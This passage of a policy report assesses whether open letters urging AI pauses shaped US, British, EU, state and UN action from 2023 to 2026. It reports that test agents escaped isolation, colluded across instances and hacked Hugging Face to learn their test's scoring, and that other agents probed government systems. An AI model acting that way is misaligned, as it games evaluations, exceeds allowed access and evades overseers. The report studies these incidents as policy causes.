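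On 30 October 2023, five weeks after this verdict, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained a binding reporting rule. The rule used a compute threshold, meaning that it applied to models whose training took more than a set amount of calculation. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

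Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the reporting duty began at roughly five times that amount. The order gave nobody the power to stop a training run, so a company that had reported could continue.

The order matches the pause letter's requests fairly well. The signers had asked for tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and for watermarks on AI-generated content, and the order dealt with all three. But AI policy researchers had been proposing similar measures independently, and Biden had worries of his own. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, learned about voice cloning, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. Reed's account is the closest thing on the public record to an insider's explanation, and it starts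 with Biden's encounters with the technology rather than with any letter.

Any gains the appeals made in 2023 were lost when Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025. The Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, which described the order as a drag on innovation. Trump could act alone because Congress had put nothing into law. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group under Chuck Schumer had recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but there was little follow-up, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

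### From the superintelligence statement to the summer of 2026

Federal policy moved away from restraint after the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Seven weeks later, on 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a policy framework. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law could override state AI laws such as Colorado's.

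None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out, so the courts have to decide whether they can displace a state's law.

The statement's signers can't have provoked any of this, because the campaign against state laws was already months old when they published. It had already suffered a heavy defeat on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the timeline in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In the federal record, the statement with the most signatures and the broadest political support had no visible effect in the half-year after its launch.

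By June 2026 the administration was nevertheless taking frontier models more seriously. The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, set up classified tests of AI models. It came about a month before the employees' letter, so the letter could not have prompted it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, later complained that the resulting framework for reviewing frontier models was secret, and its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress could not write good rules without seeing it.

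Members of Congress were also working on AI legislation before the employees made their appeal. In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden certain state laws for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, five days before Pacing the Frontier appeared, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It applies only to developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, which is no longer in force.

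### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

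The attack is the most serious rival explanation for anything Washington did later in the year. Pacing the Frontier appeared about two weeks after the attack, so both preceded whatever officials did in August and September. The attack may also have pushed some employees to sign the letter. If it prompted both the signatures and the policy, the letter and the policy would appear together even if no official had read the letter.

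When officials gave a specific reason for acting, they usually cited an incident. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the hacking. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia and former technology executive, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment", ABC News reported. Other incidents followed the hacking. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and in late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

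The letter may still have mattered. Officials could have treated the attack as an ordinary hacking case and left it to prosecutors. The employees, and later the company heads, offered them another interpretation, that it was an early sign of developers losing control of their systems. In Kingdon's terms, the breach supplied the problem and perhaps opened the policy window, and the appeals competed with other proposals for adoption. No comparison can properly separate the letter's effect from the breach's, because there is no comparable case with the breach but no letter. The closest is the previous autumn, when a much larger appeal arrived without a breach and federal policy moved away from restraint. But the signers, the request and the state of the technology also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

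### Trump's refusal and the White House Accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's), industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

Two days later, Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy." He argued that the United States needed light regulation to stay ahead in its contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Trump and his allies also dismissed the executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving. These executives were some of the best-informed people in the industry, but Trump was also taking advice from people with interests of their own. *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (The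 New Indian Express, 2026) names Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

Other leading Republicans gave the executives little help. Vice President JD Vance urged caution about regulation, and Mike Johnson, the House speaker, largely deferred to the White House. Some lawmakers doubted that Congress could act. Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing other things Congress had failed to do.

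Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms at length. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and controls to keep them from hacking into systems;
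- an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explained that it names no government auditor and sets no single method of testing, so companies can choose who audits them and how. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". A regulator might still try to treat a broken public promise as deception under consumer law, but that would be slow and uncertain.

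Officials presented the Accord as an alternative to regulation. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The same day he promised never to stifle the technology, partly because America was "leading by a lot", though a big lead could equally be a reason to think the country could slow down without losing it. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

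None of the four layers slows AI development or creates a means of slowing it, which was the appeals' central request. The third layer comes closer because it resembles Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, although an auditor who visits is much weaker than one who works inside the company. The promise to prevent hacking matches the summer's incidents more closely than any appeal, and Mascellino connected it to the companies' own disclosures.

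Pacing the Frontier had asked Washington to support an international effort, and Trump's September summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, came closer to meeting that request. The two agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. This is a modest start on what the employees wanted, though a reporting channel falls far short of a way to slow development together.

### Public opinion and the midterms

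Politicians might also have changed their positions because public opinion had shifted. Pollsters have asked Americans since 2023 about slowing or halting AI, but their polls differ enough in sponsor, sample and wording to affect how much weight each result deserves.

| Poll | Sponsor and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Rethink Priorities, a research group; about 2,400 US adults | Support or oppose a pause on AI research | About half in support, a quarter opposed |
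| Summer 2023 | AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation; YouGov poll of 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute, organiser of two of the appeals; 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% chose either "not until proven safe and controllable" or "never" |
| November 2026 | NBC exit poll of midterm voters | Whether AI will help or harm society more | Two-thirds said harm |

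Rethink Priorities found less support for a pause than YouGov found with other wordings, which suggests that many people have no firm view and respond to the phrasing. The 64% in the third poll combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban. The exit poll had no question about halting AI. Still, every poll leans the same way, and the results are too lopsided for favorable wording to explain them all.

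Most voters in the 2023 poll already wanted AI to slow down, but Congress passed nothing. By 2026 the issue had started to affect how people voted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called the two together a "crucial or major factor". Because the question combined them, the result doesn't separate concern about AI from concern about local construction.

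The second worry, about data centres, probably mattered more. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to them helped to shape key races, and forty-three cities voted to restrict them. Christopher Gardner (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* that AI was on the ballot mainly in the form of data centres. In Texas and Ohio, winning Democrats used voters' unease about the facilities against Republican incumbents, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

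Congress responded first to the worry about electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres. None of the five appeals included such a measure.

Democrats took both houses of Congress on 3 November, but a victory that included the party's first Kansas Senate seat since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*) surely had causes besides AI. The results for the two rival AI funding groups don't show how much AI mattered. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make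 Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But Leading the Future backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI, so its higher win rate is weak evidence of what voters thought.

The change of majority had one quick effect on the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from adding new duties for AI developers in the areas it covered. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline under which the federal rules would set a minimum and leave stronger state laws in force. The outline came sixteen days after the election and nearly four months after the employees' letter, so the election explains its timing much better.

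An appeal can work by changing public opinion, so public opinion isn't purely a rival explanation. Tegmark thought the polls had shifted after the pause letter. If he is right, some of the credit given to voters in 2026 belongs to people who signed appeals in 2023. But people could notice a construction site or a higher electricity bill without an open letter, and the polls in the table used different questions, so they can't show how far opinion on AI moved or why.

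### The renewed calls of 30 November

On 30 November, with a friendlier Congress due in January, Amodei wrote in an essay that the government should have the power to temporarily halt development of advanced AI, one of several legislative priorities he set out. Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that the Democratic victories and public concern had made safety legislation more likely. It also reported that Anthropic had delayed work on a new model.

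The White House then set dates for the Accord. On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Trump had created the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, in October under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have board committees meet by the same day.

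The companies had already promised all of these in September, so the new calls may have sped up the schedule but didn't change what was on it. The White House statement repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". It did not mention a power to halt development.

Congress was still arguing over who should write the rules. At a conference in Washington on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to blocking state laws for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The technology industry's trade association wanted one national standard. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that all the panellists thought AI needed more oversight, and that there was still no comprehensive federal law. According to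 Lau and colleagues, incoming Democratic committee chairs had lobbied to protect their own jurisdiction by opposing a special House committee on AI.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes there, so even a united party will need four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and, on the House count in early December, about 31 Republican representatives. Trump's view is therefore decisive unless a large part of his party breaks with him. The proposals under discussion, which include a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, range from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, and the most ambitious are the furthest from passing.

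### Did the appeals prepare the ground or make law easier to avoid?

The four-part test gives different answers for different measures.

| Federal measure | Timing | Match with the appeals | Main rival causes | Likely influence of the appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | After two appeals, but White House work on AI was older | Partial | ChatGPT, GPT-4, earlier policy work | Some |
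| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Same | Fairly close on tracking models and computing power | Same, plus Biden's own worries | Some |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | After the superintelligence statement, but the campaign behind it was older | Opposite | Push for a single light national standard | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Before the employees' letter | Partial, on audits and disclosure | Dispute over state laws; Biden's earlier order | Slight and indirect |
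| White House Accord, September 2026 | After all five appeals and Amodei's essay | Poor on pacing, partial on outside evaluators | Hugging Face breach and later incidents | Some, on content more than timing |

On one reading, the appeals helped bring about the Accord. In mid-September Trump was calling limits on AI a conspiracy, but by the end of the month he had signed a text which accepts that models may hack into systems and that outsiders should check the controls. The heads of three of the six companies had already said in public that they wanted safety measures to catch up, so a deal was readily available. The text also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". There is a precedent in 2023, when a binding order followed the companies' voluntary promises by about three months.

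On the other reading, the appeals gave the government an easy alternative to binding rules. Executives asked for oversight, and the president responded with a ceremony and a promise that he can't enforce. Frontier developers were already testing their own models before they signed, so much of the first layer required little new work from them. Officials could then claim to have dealt with the problem. The 2023 precedent is also weaker on this reading, because the binding order that followed the promises disappeared with a change of president.

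Which reading is right depends on what would have happened without the Accord. A voluntary promise can only replace a law that had some chance of passing, and in September 2026 no federal AI law was close to passing. So the Accord probably did little harm when Trump signed it, and it gave the companies some commitments with dates that outsiders can check. It also didn't stop Trahan from revising her bill in November to leave stronger state laws in place. The harm could grow after January, when a Democratic Congress can send Trump a bill. If he vetoes one on the grounds that the companies are already policing themselves, the second reading will be the better one.

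## Have they had more effect in Britain, Europe, the American states and the United Nations?

Britain has the clearest case of an appeal reaching the head of a government. On 26 October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in a speech on the risks of AI. In it he announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Three years later, after two changes of prime minister, the institute is well regarded, but Britain still has no law on frontier models.

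### Britain in 2023

The British government was already working on AI before the pause letter. In mid-March 2023 it published a strategy paper promising a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, mainly to build up British capability. A week after the letter, it published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. In April ministers gave the taskforce £100 million.

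Ministers changed their tone in late May. Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis on 24 May, and Downing Street's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. Six days later, all three men signed the one-sentence statement. Sunak responded that the government was looking at the issue very carefully, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could do catastrophic harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which a later government renamed the AI Security Institute.

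The appeal does well on timing and very well on citation, but less well on match. The statement contained no specific request, although the pause letter had called for public funding of safety research. The main rival explanation is that the company heads had already made their case to Sunak in person, so he might have held the summit and founded the institute without any published statement. But the statement gave him several hundred other names, many of them professors with no company to promote, and he cited them. A fair guess is that it helped turn a taskforce about British competitiveness into an institute about safety.

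### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won the election but never produced a bill, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recounts. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, has been trying to hold the government to that promise.

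Starting in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, about three ControlAI staff wrote to politicians cold, briefed those who agreed to meet and asked them to back a short statement publicly. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post co-written by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports 125 backers from more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. The post declares a conflict of interest, because it was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI.

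The backers endorsed less than the campaign's name suggests, and none of them endorsed a ban by signing. The first sentence of their statement repeats the wording of the 2023 appeal, attributing it to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads. The rest welcomes specialised AI for its benefits to growth and public services, describes superintelligent systems as a danger to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The campaign is still good evidence that an appeal can give allies something to cite, because ControlAI's staff built their request around the 2023 appeal and persuaded about half of those who heard it.

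lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and finds that it recruited politicians unusually fast for its size. That may be true, but fast recruitment doesn't produce a law. In the most successful comparison, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, 64% of the Commons. Parliament passed the law three and a half years after the campaign's launch. ControlAI's backers amount to about 7% of MPs. Its supporters have sent more than 10,000 emails to British politicians, which lgonza credits with only five to ten of the sign-ups.

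Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza's count. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, but ministers decide which bills the government introduces.

ControlAI's supporters did get the subject debated. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer urged ministers to stop anyone from building superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international ban. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government rejected the idea of a "kill switch".

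On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026). Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Bills like Sobel's rarely become law without government support, and this one was not due for its second reading until 13 November.

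Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, refused for an unusual reason. He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a technology lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought this overstated the law. Developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners, but that does not amount to a ban.

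Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for an AI bill that September, with an independent regulator to enforce it. According to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, the committee's chairman is Alex Sobel, so its call may not be a separate source of pressure.

### What moved British ministers in late 2026

Ministers did take narrower action that autumn. In September, Figueiredo (2026) had reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that they were exploring targeted measures on national security. On 19 October they tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel had also tried to amend. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment as a way for the government to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations.

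Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the amendment went much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. It would apply to developers whose models an energy company or data centre relies on. She also objected that Parliament would have about a day to examine it. If she is right about the scope, this would be Britain's first binding power over frontier developers. By contrast, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the minister's pledges that month contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

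On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) bases its concern on recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and got into government systems. In the Lords, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lionel Tarassenko wanted to put the AI Security Institute's powers into law and based his case on the Hugging Face breach.

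Burnham went furthest on 30 November, when he told MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out four guardrails for an international agreement, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on them in November 2027. None of the four would slow AI developers down, and the announcement included no bill on frontier models.

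Burnham credited others for his speech, not the employees behind Pacing the Frontier, although they shared his concern about recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute and pointed to a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. He had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, cited the Statement on Superintelligence as a sign of growing political momentum for an international ban. But he credited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, with getting lawmakers' attention through his warning, which followed a summer of escaped agents.

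The case that the appeals of 2025 and 2026 influenced the British government is therefore weak. The case for the 2023 statement is stronger, though its influence was indirect. It helped to produce an institute whose staff now brief the prime minister in private, with far more access than any campaigner, and who can go on giving advice for years after a public letter's week of news coverage. The institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and the autumn Budget added another £120 million, as techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) noted. When officials there concluded that current safety methods might not be adequate for much more capable systems, Burnham repeated their warning to Parliament.

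### The European Union: an appeal that arrived mid-negotiation

The EU's AI Act is the only law in these four venues that places binding duties on every large developer selling across a whole continent. Judging by the dates, the pause letter probably did not lead to the Act's duties on general-purpose models, even though they took shape in the months after it was published.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
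| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act, aimed at risky uses of AI, with no duties specific to general-purpose models |
| May 2022 | France, then chairing the Council of member states, proposes duties for general-purpose AI |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees a text with such duties, leaving the details for later |
| 14 March 2023 | News emerges that the European Parliament's lead negotiators have drafted stronger ones |
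| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 17 April 2023 | Twelve members of the Parliament (MEPs) answer it |
| June 2023 | The Parliament adopts a position with duties for foundation models |
| December 2023 | The Parliament and the Council agree on the final rules |

The duties had been under negotiation for at least ten months before the letter. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for them since 2021, so much of any credit it deserves in Brussels is for ordinary lobbying over detailed amendments.

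The MEPs' answer is still the best direct evidence in any of these venues. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they said they shared some of the concerns in the institute's letter and agreed with its "core message", which they took to be the need for serious political attention. They disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not endorse a pause, but they committed to writing rules specifically for foundation models into the Act. The Parliament never voted on this text, but the signers were drafting the law and included both lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, and members of five political groups.

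They would probably have done the same without the pause letter, though perhaps more slowly. Agence Europe reported that new systems such as ChatGPT had led MEPs to postpone a committee vote planned for 26 April and reconsider their text. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) noted that another group of AI experts had just called for a wider Act. According to Fox News, Tudorache told reporters that the call for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist" but "another signal" that the issue needed attention. "Another" suggests that he saw the letter as one source of pressure among several.

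The MEPs also asked the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Joe Biden to convene a world summit on AI, but Sunak convened one instead. In September 2023 von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement in her annual address to the Parliament, after the MEPs had adopted their position.

The appeals may have mattered more in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy, lobbied by European AI start-ups, tried to replace binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct. The negotiators kept the duties. Eight months of public warnings had made it harder to argue that the largest models needed no rules, but nobody has shown that the warnings decided the outcome. The Future of Life Institute claimed in September 2023 that the EU had strengthened its draft law since the pause letter. The draft had become stricter, but most of the changes also had other causes.

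Since August 2025, every company that offers a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the data used to train the model. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, pose "systemic risk". Their developers must also notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

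Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Of all the powers in these laws, the power to restrict or withdraw a model comes closest to a means of slowing AI development. But it applies to models on sale, so a developer could still train the same model and use it internally or sell it elsewhere.

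### California and New York

State legislators came closer than Congress to limiting what developers may release, but their governors removed the limits. California's SB 1047, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred companies from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

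Newsom asked a group of academics what to do instead, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, largely on their recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places the heaviest duties on companies above a revenue cut-off. Those companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

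Much the same happened in New York. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act, and the version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would also have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after the sponsors accepted amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must publish and follow safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers.

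Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced another Californian bill, SB 813, in 2025. In its original form, it would let state-approved private bodies certify that a model meets safety standards. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm from the model. This would reward developers for taking care, but it would give the state no way to stop those that skipped certification.

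There is little evidence here that the appeals led to legislation. SB 53's opening findings rely on the academics Newsom convened and don't mention the open letters. The clearer link is that some of the same people supported both the appeals and the bills. Prominent signers of the 2023 appeals, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, spoke up for SB 1047. Wiener signed the Red Lines call, but it launched nine days after the legislature passed SB 53. Encode AI co-sponsored SB 53 and later helped with Pacing the Frontier. In these last two cases, people worked on the law before they joined the appeal. It is more accurate to describe one network of advocates who write open letters and draft bills than to say the letters caused the laws.

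### The United Nations and the end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines set the most testable goal of any appeal, an international agreement by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not reached one.

The UN's main achievements on AI came from a process that began before the call. In August 2025, a month before the call, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance, as governments had promised in 2024. The Assembly restricted both to non-military AI, so neither covers nuclear launch authority, the campaign's example. It also told the panel to keep its reports "non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a danger but can't propose a prohibition.

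The United States opposed an international agreement on red lines from the start. Two days after the campaign's launch, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his country totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Because the leading AI companies are American, an agreement that excludes the United States would not cover most of the companies it is meant to restrain.

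Governments were paying the subject more attention by September 2026, when Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. World leaders at the UN that week called for pacing and coordination. The Future of Life Institute welcomed their calls but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York also called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, eleven years after the open letter on that subject.

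On the campaign's nuclear example, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is brief and informal, and it came ten months before the campaign began. Burnham's proposed compact is the most promising route to a broader agreement, but even if the G20 signs it on schedule, it will be almost a year late and will contain principles rather than the prohibitions the campaign wanted.

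### Institutes and disclosure instead of limits

Across these venues, governments have mostly responded to warnings about AI by finding out more about it.

| Measure | Timing | Citation by officials | Match with the appeals | Main rival causes | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British summit and institute, 2023 | After two appeals, but the taskforce was older | Prime minister quoted one | Partial | Private talks with company heads; ChatGPT | Fairly strong |
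| British cyber amendment and G20 plan, 2026 | After all five | Officials cited incidents and the institute | Partial | Breaches and cyberattacks | Some, through the institute |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Negotiations came first | MEPs' letter | Partial | ChatGPT; the Council's earlier text | Some, on speed and strength |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | After the 2023 appeals | None in SB 53's findings | Poor on pauses, better on oversight | SB 1047; Newsom's academics | Slight |
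| UN panel and dialogue | Agreed before the Red Lines call | None | Poor | The 2024 promise | None from that call |

A government can found an institute or demand a report on its own authority, at little cost to its economy, but a limit on training would send the work abroad unless other countries adopted it too. Disclosure is also easier to defend to people who doubt the danger, because a company with nothing alarming to report loses little by complying. Newsom and Hochul could both sign transparency laws after refusing limits, without having to decide whether superintelligence was near.

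The signers of the pause letter did not get a pause, but they had also asked for capable regulators, oversight of powerful systems and money for safety research, and governments have delivered parts of all three. Any future limit would need some of this, because nobody can enforce a cap on capability without a way to measure it. The signers of the Statement on Superintelligence asked only for a prohibition, and as Breese pointed out a year later, no country had a law specifically on superintelligence.

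## What exactly would be limited, and does vagueness help or hurt?

Officials who enforce a limit on AI have to know what to measure, who judges whether a developer has exceeded it, and when the limit ends. The appeals left most of this unspecified.

| Phrase | What an official might measure | Who decides | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| "more powerful than GPT-4" (2023) | Training compute or test scores | Companies, or governments if companies can't agree | After at least six months |
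| "superintelligence" (2025) | Performance against people on nearly all mental tasks | Nobody named | When the conditions in the next two rows hold |
| "broad scientific consensus" (2025) | Share of experts who think it can be built safely | Nobody named | This is an end condition |
| "strong public buy-in" (2025) | Polls, referendums or votes in parliament | Nobody named | This is an end condition |
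| "pace the frontier of automated AI development" (2026) | Speed of progress, or how much AI research AI does | The US government and unnamed partners | No limit has begun |

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

In 2023 an official could have compared a new model with GPT-4 by the compute used to train it or by what it could do. GPT-4 was near the top on both measures, so the choice hardly mattered at first. It soon became important because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute.

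Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the speed of this improvement in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They found that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. Starting from GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a threefold yearly fall gives:

compute needed after t years = 2 × 10^25 ÷ 3^t

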